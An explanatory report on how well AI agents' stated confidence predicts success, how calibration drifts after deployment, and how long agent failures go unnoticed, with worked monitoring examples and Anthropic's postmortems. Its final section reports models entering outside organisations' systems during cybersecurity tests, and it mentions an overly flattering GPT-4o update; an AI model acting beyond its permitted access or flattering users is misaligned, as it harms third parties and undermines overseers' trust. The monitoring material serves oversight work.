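*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether confidence becomes more reliable as a system sees more of its own work. The study used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. One agent wrote each change, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent made estimates before the work, when it could read only the task and the code, and afterwards, when it reviewed the finished change.

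| Model | Success rate | Average confidence afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

All three were badly overconfident afterwards, and seeing the finished change didn't help them rank successes above failures. The estimates made beforehand had slightly higher AUROCs, but the intervals are wide (0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-5.2-Codex before the task and 0.46 to 0.70 after), so the difference could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the task required an exact setting that it couldn't look up. The reviewer of the finished change estimated 82%, but the change failed.

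Models are also overconfident when asked for estimates before a task. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99%. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) asked models to estimate their chances on command-line tasks before starting, and all of them were overconfident. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder benchmark, the models lowered their estimates by less than their success rates fell, so the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

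Confidence estimates made during a task show why ECE should be reported with a measure of discrimination such as AUROC. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the task, Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence fell from 58% to 17%. Its ECE improved from 0.31 to 0.21, but its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. Confidence fell on both successes and failures, so the agent had become more pessimistic without getting better at spotting failures.

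Kaddour and colleagues also told reviewers to look for bugs before estimating. This reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5, at a little over twice the cost. Claude's AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, which may be a real gain, though the sample is too small to be sure. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell by about the same amount on good and bad changes.

Ordinary software could have made that correction with less computation. Platt scaling fits a curve that converts stated confidence into the observed success rate, and it cut the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews to 0.01. But a rescaling that keeps the estimates in the same order can't change AUROC. Because the AUROC was 0.58, most of the corrected estimates would have to be close to the overall success rate of 35%, so they would vary little, much like system F's constant 80%. A company would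 also have to repeat the correction if the relation between confidence and success changed after deployment.

### Calibration and discrimination in agents since 2024

Rabanser and colleagues measured both properties across 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted each of 165 GAIA tasks and 26 τ-bench airline tasks five times. After each task, the agent saw its full history and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The team chose to ask for a rating because most users of commercial models have no other way to measure confidence.

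They found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA gives the scores. The team reports 1 − ECE and 1 − Brier score, so that higher is better, and the table below converts them back. The last column is a(1 − a), the Brier score an agent with accuracy a would get if it always gave a as its confidence.

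| Agent on GAIA | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 79.2% | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Best calibrated | 68.5% | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Least accurate | 12.9% | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.11 |

The most accurate agent had the lowest AUROC of all 15. The least accurate was very overconfident, but it ranked its answers fairly well, so rescaling could make its confidence useful. Only two agents, the best-calibrated one and GPT-5.5, clearly beat the constant forecast. The comparison is demanding because the forecast uses the agent's accuracy, which isn't available to the agent in advance. But a company can measure that accuracy by testing the agent, and for most of these agents it would have been a better forecast than the agent's own estimates.

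Part of the improvement in calibration could come from accuracy alone. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every task has an ECE of 0.77 if it gets 13% of them right and 0.11 if it gets 79% right, but in both cases its confidence gives no indication of which tasks it will get right. Accuracy can't explain all of the improvement, since the best-calibrated agent was the fourth most accurate.

On τ-bench, ECE and AUROC improved together across three models released between early 2024 and April 2026. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest, had an ECE of 0.67 and an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than random ranking, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had an ECE of 0.27 and an AUROC of 0.57, according to Princeton's *taubench airline* page. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 0.11 and 0.72 for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026.

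Rabanser and colleagues suggest that failure is easier to foresee on τ-bench because the agent has a limited set of actions and the simulated customer reacts to them. On GAIA, an agent searches the open web and may get no sign that it has found the wrong page.

The τ-bench trend rests on very few tasks. GPT-5.5 got 79.5% right, so its AUROC depends on the equivalent of about five failed tasks out of 26. Rabanser and colleagues also found that, for most models on τ-bench, declining the least confident cases improved accuracy no more than declining cases at random. The only exceptions were Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, for which declining by confidence was modestly better.

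Errors in the answer key distort these measures too. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but the team left out 24 that an earlier audit had found faulty. Calibration looked much better without them, because an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Such errors can also lower AUROC, and they matter more as agents improve, since a larger share of the remaining "failures" are correct answers. An evaluator should check an accurate agent's most confident failures by hand before concluding that the agent can't recognise its mistakes.

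## Tracking calibration after deployment

A pre-launch test measures how an agent's confidence relates to its success, using the model, prompt, tools and cases available at the time. This relationship can change after launch, and researchers call the change calibration drift.

Suppose a refund agent works under an error penalty of L = 9, so it acts only when it is at least 90% confident. At launch, the refunds it marks as 90% confident are right 92% of the time and earn an average of 0.92 − 9 × 0.08 = 0.20 points each. A year later, refunds marked 90% are right only 82% of the time, and the average is 0.82 − 9 × 0.18 = −0.80 points. The agent still reports 90% and acts on as many cases as before, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show up in its coverage or average confidence.

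### What causes drift

A change in the mix of cases can cause a drop like this even if the agent handles each kind as well as before. Suppose it reports 90% confidence on both domestic and foreign refunds, but gets 94% of the domestic ones right and 74% of the foreign ones. When foreign refunds make up 10% of the total, it is right 92% of the time. When they make up 60%, it is right 82% of the time. If its confidence had been accurate for each kind separately, the new mix would not have made it miscalibrated.

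The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change. If a company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, an agent that still follows the old rule will be confidently wrong about requests it used to handle well. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* gives the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of death after heart surgery. EuroSCORE became outdated because patients' outcomes improved quickly.

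Using a model can also change this relation. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* warns that using T-MACS, a heart-risk model, changes which patients doctors see and how the inputs relate to outcomes. Similarly, people who learn what kind of refund request an agent approves may send more requests of that kind, including false ones.

In other cases the system itself has changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the model, the retrieval system, the tools, user feedback and the refusal policy as possible sources of drift. Even one line in the prompt can affect calibration. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which models judged their own knowledge less well when told to be decisive. Further training can also worsen calibration, according to reinforcement learning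 studies cited in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026).

### Intercept and slope

To detect a change, an evaluator needs a reference period, such as the first few thousand cases after launch, during which the model, prompt and tools stay the same. The evaluator then compares later periods with it. Expected calibration error can show that calibration got worse, but not how. Medical statisticians instead fit a line:

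log-odds of success = intercept + slope × log-odds of stated confidence

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and about 2.2 at 90%. Perfect calibration gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. If the slope is 1, a negative intercept means the system is overconfident at every level. A slope below 1 means its confidence is too extreme in both directions. *Perioperative risk scores* describes such a model, which predicts a risk near 100% for patients whose real risk is 75%, and near 0% for patients whose real risk is 25%.

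Two different kinds of drift can produce the refund agent's 82%:

| Stated confidence | Success rate if the intercept falls to −0.68 | Success rate if the slope falls to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 43% | 57% |
| 90% | 82% | 82% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% |

An evaluator who looked only at the 90% cases couldn't tell these apart, but they need different corrections.

*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) fitted an equivalent formula to an image classifier that separates vehicles from animals. The slope was 0.17, so when the classifier gave a 99% probability that a picture contained a vehicle, the real probability was about 66%.

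When a language model states 100% confidence, the log-odds are infinite, so the evaluator has to cap the figure, for example at 99.5%, and use the same cap in every period. If nearly all of a model's confidence figures lie between 90% and 100%, the data contain little information about the slope, and the success rate at each frequently stated value is more useful.

### What happened to clinical models

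The longest records of calibration drift come from hospitals. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict which patients would develop kidney injury during their hospital stay. They trained the models on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on the next nine years of admissions. All seven maintained their discrimination but came to overpredict risk. This overprediction grew over time in the regression models and stayed small in the random forest and the neural network.

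In *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis (2017) also examined deaths within 30 days of admission and found that overprediction grew as event rates declined. A model trained on data from a period with more injuries will keep predicting too many. If it still ranks patients correctly, the error doesn't lower its AUROC.

Newer studies have found the same pattern. *Validation is not enough* followed several clinical AI systems after deployment and found that their calibration slopes and intercepts drifted substantially while AUROC stayed acceptable for long periods. Moving a model to a new place can have the same effect. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, a thyroid cancer model had an AUROC near 0.90 on patients from elsewhere, but its calibration slope was only 0.30, and 61 events occurred for every 100 it predicted.

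The evidence on which models drift least is mixed, so a company shouldn't assume that its type of model is safe from drift. Davis concluded that regression models need more frequent checks than machine-learning models. But *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression kept calibration slopes near 1 in later periods, while tree-based models had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93.

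Drift matters only when it changes which side of the threshold a case belongs on. If the refund agent succeeds on only 96% of the cases it rates at 99%, it should still act on them at L = 9. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* tested models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury at different hospitals. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis, but the models remained as useful for clinical decisions as before.

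### Windows and alarms

After the reference period, the evaluator recalculates the results over a rolling window of recent cases. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* used a 2,000-patient window for models that predicted COVID-19 survival in New York. The window moved forward 500 patients at a time, and the team updated a model whenever its miscalibration passed a set limit.

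A short window gives uncertain results. If 41 of 50 refunds marked as 90% confident are right, the success rate is 82%, but the 95% interval runs from 69% to 90%. With 164 of 200 right, the interval runs from 76% to 87%, clearly below the 90% the agent needs. A long window responds slowly because older cases dilute the change. If the success rate fell from 92% to 82% 500 cases ago, the average over a 2,000-case window is still 89.5%.

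Evaluators should keep a separate window for each decision class. If 900 file edits and 100 payments share a window, and the rate for payments alone falls from 92% to 82%, the combined rate drops by one point. Small classes may take months to fill a window.

Repeated checks also produce false alarms. If an evaluator runs 52 independent weekly tests at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a stable system is 93%. With ten tests, the chance is 40%. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of planned checks, which gives about 0.1% for each weekly test.

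Another method is the CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, which factories have used since the 1950s. It adds up evidence case by case and resets to zero when the total would turn negative:

new total = max(0, old total + evidence from the latest case)

To detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 82%, the chart adds ln(0.82/0.90) = −0.09 to a running total for each right answer and ln(0.18/0.10) = +0.59 for each wrong one. While the agent is right at least 90% of the time, the total keeps falling back towards zero. At 82%, the total rises by about 0.03 per case and would pass an alarm limit of 5 after roughly 150 cases on average. A lower limit would detect the change sooner but give more false alarms. Franck and colleagues extend the method to cases with different levels of confidence and use simulations to set the limit. Their chart needs only predictions and outcomes, so it would also work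 with a commercial language model whose inner workings are secret.

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) describes a method that stays valid however often someone checks the results. The monitor ranks each new result among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so a gambler who bets on the next rank can't expect to make money. The monitor simulates such bets, adjusts them based on past ranks, and raises an alarm if the gambler's money grows to 20 times the starting amount. In a stable system, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1 in 20.

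Farran's monitor detects changes but not miscalibration that was there from the start, so the evaluator still has to test calibration at launch. It can also miss a change permanently, because new results stop looking unusual as results from after the change accumulate. Farran tested it on synthetic numerical forecasts, where it was slow to detect changes that began in one part of the data. It is unclear how well it would work on an agent's right and wrong answers.

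A few bad records can look like drift. Ebrahim (2026), in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression*, found that one corrupted record in a thousand raised the false-alarm rate of a standard test from 5% to 12%, and ten raised it to 63%. Ebrahim's own test compares predictions with outcomes by group, which keeps one record from dominating the result. Its false-alarm rates were about 6% with one corrupted record and 10% with ten. A grading mistake on a case where an agent was 99.9% confident could have a similar effect, so evaluators should rule out such mistakes before changing the agent.

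### Late and missing outcomes

All these methods depend on knowing whether the agent was right, and a company may not find out for months. Suppose staff discover half of the wrong refunds within a week and the rest over the next two months. If the real success rate is 82%, then after a week they have found errors in 9% of refunds. A company that counts all the others as right will see a success rate of 91%, just above the 90% it needs.

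It should compare refunds of the same age instead. In the reference period, 8% of refunds were wrong, and staff had found errors in 4% after a week. If they now find errors in 9% after a week, that is an early sign of trouble, unless they have become better at finding errors. Reviewers can also judge a small random sample straight away.

Some signals don't require outcomes. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) tracks a model's average uncertainty as well as its calibration error on delayed outcomes. A change in uncertainty is only a hint, and in the refund example average confidence didn't change. *Validation is not enough* found that missing inputs, delayed data and changes in which data were available often preceded calibration loss, and tracked it better than changes in the patient population did. For an agent, the equivalents would be failed tool calls and empty search results, though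 nobody has shown that they predict drift equally well.

The other obstacle is that outcomes are often known only for cases the system acted on. An agent that declines every case where its confidence is below 90% produces no evidence about whether its 70% claims are right 70% of the time. If the company raises the cut-off to 95% after an alarm, it also stops seeing outcomes between 90% and 95%, so it can't tell when the agent's calibration has recovered.

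The company therefore needs graded test runs on a sample of declined cases. Suppose the agent acts on 400 of 1,000 cases and gets 368 right. Reviewers check a random 60 of the 600 it declined and find that it would have got 30 right. Each sampled case represents ten declined cases, so the agent would have got about 300 of the 600 right, and its estimated success rate on all 1,000 is 66.8%. Adding the 60 to the 400 without weights would give 86.5%. The company should also use these weights when it calculates the intercept and slope.

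### Drift in language models

The clinical measures also work for language models because they require only a confidence figure and an outcome. But hospitals routinely record kidney injuries, whereas someone has to judge whether an agent's answer was right. A clinical model also gives the same risk each time it receives the same patient data, while a language model may report different confidence when asked the same question twice. The language model's provider can also replace it overnight. The overprediction that developed in clinical models is not a reason to expect language models to become overconfident.

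There is little direct evidence on how a deployed language model's calibration changes over time. Most studies compare answers or decisions instead. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several of these studies. In one, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name in OpenAI's API, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

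*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (November 2026) had different versions of the same models review the same research papers. With one set of instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended accepting 95% of the papers and Opus 5.5 only 21%. The difference remained large when both were told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, with Opus 4.6 accepting 92% and Opus 5.5 accepting 12%. These figures show a change in decisions, and the newer version's stated confidence could be better or worse calibrated. But a company that had chosen a cut-off for the older version's ratings would have to choose it again.

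Upgrading to a better-calibrated model can cause problems if the software still corrects for the old model's overconfidence. Newer models were better calibrated in Rabanser and colleagues' tests on τ-bench. Suppose a company's software lowers an overconfident model's 90% confidence to 70%. If the company switches to a model that is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, the old correction will make the agent hand over cases it should handle.

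Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* comes closer to tracking chatbots over time. The British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of the questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and in a handful of cases their answers were clearly inconsistent.

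None of the report's five criteria compares stated confidence with accuracy, although its subtitle refers to a "confidence problem". The transparency score covers whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty, and the consistency score covers whether its answers stay materially the same. A chatbot that gave the same wrong answer every day could score well on consistency. To measure calibration drift, Full Fact could ask for a probability with each answer. Ten weeks would then give about 1,540 graded forecasts per chatbot, but on only 22 separate questions, so the results would be much less precise than if each forecast were on a separate question.

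Companies can use the same design to find the cause of drift. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of cases with known answers and rerunning it whenever the provider, model version or settings change. It also recommends periodic checks, such as once a quarter. If calibration gets worse on both the fixed set and live cases, the model, prompt or tools are the likely cause. If it gets worse only on live cases, the company should look for new kinds of cases or a changed rule. If a rule has changed, the company also needs to update the answers in the fixed set.

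Before the first comparison, an evaluator should run the fixed set at least twice on an unchanged system. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which repeated runs of the same version gave different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. Differences of that size between two versions may be due to chance.

### Responding to drift

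The first decision is whether to pause the refunds that the agent marks as 90% confident, and hand those cases over, before it is clear that the drift is real. If the drift is real, the agent loses 0.80 points on each refund it processes. If the alarm is false, it gains 0.20. Handing a case over scores 0, so pausing is better whenever the chance that the drift is real is above 0.20/(0.20 + 0.80), or 20%.

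If the agent still ranks its cases well, the company can recalibrate the agent's stated confidence to match recent results. *Learning from drops*, a review of cancer tests, recommends adjusting only the intercept when the overall level of risk has changed, and the slope as well when the predictions are too extreme or too cautious. Estimating both takes more data, so an evaluator with few recent outcomes should start with the intercept.

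Moving the cut-off is simpler than recalibrating. If the intercept has fallen to −0.68, the agent should act only when its stated confidence is above about 95%, which now corresponds to a 90% success rate. If the slope has fallen to 0.69, the new cut-off is about 96%. The error penalty and the real threshold of 90% stay the same, because the consequences of errors and handovers haven't changed. For a single type of decision, moving the cut-off has the same effect as recalibration. Recalibration is better if several types of decision use the same confidence figure with different thresholds, or if staff see the figure and rely on it.

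Neither correction makes the agent's decisions more accurate. If the agent still follows the old refund period, recalibration will only make it less confident in its mistakes, while putting the new rule in the prompt will fix them. Retraining is the larger remedy when the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed in ways nobody can write down as a rule. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* explains that hospitals don't usually start with retraining because a model trained only on a small set of new data can overfit to that data and lose what it had learned from the old data. A company that rents a commercial model may be unable to retrain it, but it can go back to an earlier version if the provider still offers one.

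Each of these changes needs a test on cases the company didn't use to make the correction, and then a new reference period. The COVID-19 study is encouraging because its updated models always outperformed the originals in later waves of the pandemic.

If the agent can no longer separate good refunds from bad ones, no cut-off will leave a useful number of cases with a 90% success rate. The company should then withdraw it from refunds, though it may still be fit for other decision classes. Running a later version on a sample of refunds in a test environment would show whether it is good enough to handle refunds again.

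## Measuring how long failures go unnoticed

A company can limit the damage from a faulty agent by pausing or repairing it, but only after learning of the fault. The time to detect runs from when a failure begins to when someone responsible recognises it. If an agent makes ten wrong payments a day, a fault that takes three days to detect causes 30 wrong payments, and one that takes three months causes about 900.

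### When the clock starts and stops

Suppose a company changes a payment agent's prompt on 1 March. The agent queues its first wrong payment on 4 March, and the money leaves the account on 10 March. An automated alert on 12 March goes unread, a supplier complains on 15 March, and the payments manager recognises the fault on 22 March.

| Clock starts at | First alert | First report | Recognition |
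|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty change | 11 days | 14 days | 21 days |
| First bad output | 8 days | 11 days | 18 days |
| First harm | 2 days | 5 days | 12 days |

All nine figures describe the same failure, so a company that wants to appear quick to notice it can report two days. The best starting point is the first bad output, because that is when the agent begins to fail. The date of the change is easier to find, since deployment logs record it, but some failures aren't caused by any change the company made. Starting at the first harm leaves out the days when the company could still have prevented that harm.

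The first alert is a poor endpoint for measuring how long a failure went unnoticed, because the alert may go unread. A monitor that raised an alert every day would also have a time to first alert of a day or less for every failure. The point at which someone recognizes the failure is harder to date, but a practical rule is to use the first written record in which someone with the authority to pause the agent identifies the fault.

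All six dates are worth recording. In this example, a week passed between the supplier's complaint and recognition of the failure. The company needed someone to read complaints and take them seriously, since better monitoring software would not have shortened that delay.

### Why the average looks too good

Companies usually summarise detection times as a mean over the failures they have detected. This mean leaves out failures that nobody has noticed yet, which tend to be the ones that take longest to detect.

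Suppose failures begin at random over a 90-day quarter, and each takes an average of 30 days to detect, with the same chance of detection every day. By the end of the quarter, the company will have detected about 68% of them, after an average of only 18 days, and the other 32% will still be undetected.

The mean can also rise because a company searches more thoroughly for failures. Suppose it has detected five failures after an average of five days, and an audit then uncovers one that began 230 days ago. The mean rises from 5 to 42.5 days, so a manager with a target for this figure has a reason not to order the audit.

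Medical researchers face a similar problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. Averaging only the patients who died would understate survival. Survival analysis keeps the others in the calculation for as long as the researchers observed them. The standard method, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, works as follows for detection times:

share still undetected = product, over all detection days so far, of (1 − failures detected that day ÷ failures still under observation)

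The method needs a list of failures that includes the undetected ones. A company doesn't have such a list for real failures, but it can make one by planting failures itself. Suppose it plants ten and watches for 30 days. Staff detect six, on days 1, 2, 4, 7, 12 and 20. The company has to remove two on day 10 because another team needs the test accounts, and the last two are still undetected on day 30.

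| Day | Under observation | Detected | Share still undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 60% |
| 12 | 4 | 1 | 45% |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 30% |

The mean over the six detected failures is 7.7 days. The median in the table is 12 days, the first day on which the undetected share is below half. An estimated 30% of failures go unnoticed for more than 30 days. These estimates are rough because there are only ten failures. They also assume that the two removed failures were no harder to detect than the rest. If the team had removed them because nobody seemed likely to notice them, the estimates would be too low.

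### Planting failures

A company can also use planted failures to measure how often reviewers recognise a failure in front of them. If it adds 40 wrong payments to the review queue and reviewers spot 20, the recognition rate is 50%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 65%. The company should block the planted payments from going through, and reviewers shouldn't know which payments are planted.

Replaying an old failure is a variant that takes less work. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes such a test of the company's automated code reviewer. Engineers gave the reviewer the code changes that had introduced a known bug, along with the related code it needed for context. It found the bug when running on Claude Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6.

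Planted failures cover only the kinds that somebody thought to plant. A team tends to plant failures its reviewers already look for, such as wrong amounts and missing approvals, so the reviewers will probably detect them faster than they would an unfamiliar failure. Copying real failures that earlier monitoring missed makes the test harder and more realistic.

### How long random review takes

Many companies have people check a random sample of an agent's decisions. The expected number of failures they find is

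failures found per day = decisions per day × failure rate × share reviewed × share recognised

Suppose an agent makes 5,000 decisions a day, 0.2% of them fail, and reviewers check 1% at random. The agent then makes ten failed decisions a day, and reviewers check 50 decisions. If they recognise every failure they see, they find on average 5,000 × 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.1 failures a day.

The average wait for the first one is 1/0.1, or 10 days. The company can be 95% sure that the wait won't exceed ln(20)/0.1, or 30 days. If reviewers recognise only half of the failures they see, both times double, to 20 and 60 days. With the planted payments above, the recognition rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%, so the average wait is between 15 and 28 days.

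The agent will have made about 100 failures by the time reviewers find the first one, or about 200 if they recognise only half of the failures they review. This number is 1 ÷ (share reviewed × share recognised), so doubling the traffic would halve the wait in days but wouldn't change how many customers suffer a failure before reviewers find one. To be 95% sure of finding a failure within a day, reviewers who recognise every failure they see would have to check 30% of decisions, or 1,500 a day.

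### Concentrating review on risky cases

Reviewers can find failures sooner without extra work if they know which decisions are more likely to fail. Suppose that 500 of the 5,000 daily decisions belong to a risky class, such as payments to new suppliers, and that eight of the ten daily failures occur there. The table shows three ways of dividing 50 reviews, assuming reviewers recognize every failure they see.

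| Risky cases reviewed | Ordinary cases reviewed | Average wait for any failure | Average wait for a failure among ordinary cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (random sample) | 45 | 10 days | 50 days |
| 25 | 25 | 2.4 days | 90 days |
| 40 | 10 | 1.6 days | 225 days |

Reviewing 40 risky cases instead of 25 shortens the average wait to detect a failure by less than a day, but it adds 135 days to the wait for a failure among ordinary cases. An even split is better unless the company is very sure of its risk classes. Whatever the split, some ordinary cases should still be picked for review at random, because a new kind of failure may begin there.

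As with samples of declined cases, the company has to weight the results before it reports an overall failure rate. With 40 risky and 10 ordinary cases, about 1.3% of the reviewed decisions are failures, compared with 0.2% of all decisions.

### Cumulative-sum monitoring

One failed decision doesn't always indicate a new problem, since most agents make some errors even when working normally. The company needs to know when errors have become more frequent. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, can detect both this increase and calibration drift. A version that uses daily failure counts is easy to run by hand.

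Suppose reviewers normally find one failure every two days, and the company wants to know quickly if that rises to two a day. It first chooses a daily allowance between the two rates. The best value is

allowance = (raised rate − normal rate) ÷ ln(raised rate ÷ normal rate)

which is 1.5/ln(4) = 1.08 here, or 1 after rounding. Each day, it then updates a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + failures found today − 1)

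It raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit, for example 4. In the following run, the failure rate rises at the start of day 5:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures found | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Running total | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The alarm comes on day 8, the fourth day of the higher rate. A rule that required four failures in a single day would have missed the change. Resetting the total at zero prevents a long good period from building up a negative balance that later failures would have to offset before the chart could raise an alarm.

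The limit sets the trade-off between delay and false alarms. These are averages for a chart that starts at zero, if failures occur independently of one another:

| Alarm limit | Days between false alarms | Delay if failures rise to two a day | Delay if failures rise to one a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 | 2.5 days | 8 days |
| 3 | 174 | 3.5 days | 15 days |
| 4 | 633 | 4.5 days | 23 days |
| 5 | 2,249 | 5.5 days | 34 days |

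Each step up in the limit makes false alarms three or four times rarer and delays detection of the larger rise by only one day. The smaller rise takes much longer to detect, because one failure a day equals the allowance and the total has no tendency to grow. A company that cares about the smaller rise should use an allowance of about 0.7.

Companies with many decision classes need higher limits. If a company runs 20 separate charts with a limit of 3, it will get a false alarm about every nine days, and staff may start to ignore the alarms. With a limit of 5, it will get one about every 16 weeks.

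### How long Anthropic took to find faults in Claude

Few public accounts give enough dates to work out how long a failure went unnoticed. Anthropic has published two about falling quality in its products. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers three faults in the systems that ran Claude in August and September 2025, and the other covers three changes to Claude Code, the company's coding product, in spring 2026.

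| Fault | Introduced | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters and syntax errors in output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Faulty word selection, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9–10 |
| The same fault, Claude Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 12 September | 17–18 |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
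| Repeated loss of earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to write shorter replies | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

These figures measure the time from the change to the main fix, so they are upper limits on the time to detect. Anthropic didn't publish when it recognised each fault. For the server fault, users began reporting worse answers in early August, but staff found the reports hard to tell apart from ordinary complaints and didn't open an investigation until late August. The time to detect that fault would therefore be a few days at most if measured to the first report, and three to four weeks if measured to recognition.

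The number of days also doesn't show how much harm the server fault did. The fault first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of them. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Evaluators should therefore report the number of affected cases alongside any time to detect.

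Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic says it will now run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

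A company can also declare a failure resolved too early. On 9 September, *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quoted a notice that listed the word-selection fault as resolved. Three days later, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added that the problem also affected Opus 3. A duration calculated on 9 September would have been about ten days, although the fault was still running.

Anthropic deliberately lowered the reasoning effort in 2026 and later called this the wrong tradeoff. Users complained soon after the change, and the company first tried to make the setting more visible. Much of the 34 days therefore went to deciding what to do, and a better monitor might not have saved much time. The loss of earlier reasoning was an ordinary bug, but it passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Finding and confirming its cause took over a week, partly because two unrelated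 experiments made the bug hard to reproduce.

In both years, much of the detection came from user complaints, as with the overly flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Complaints are less useful when the people affected don't know that anything has happened.

### When nobody affected notices

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three incidents, and a later Anthropic assessment adds a fourth. Infosecurity Magazine gives the date of the later disclosure.

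| | Event | Discovery | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three incidents | Earliest in April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July |
| One further incident | January 2026 | August | 9 September |

The earliest of the three incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for 85 to 114 days, depending on the exact date. Anthropic began searching on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and found all three within a day. The records already existed, so nearly all of the delay came before anyone searched them. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything when Anthropic contacted them on 27 July, and it was still trying to reach the third.

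Random review would probably not have helped much. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs, and the three incidents involved six of them. A 1% random sample would have had only a 6% chance of including any of the six.

The January incident shows how an average detection time can be biased by leaving out failures that have not been found yet. Anthropic's first search missed a set of records, which staff came across in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator. The incident had gone undetected for six to eight months, so an average calculated on 30 July would have left out the slowest case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incident of similar severity.

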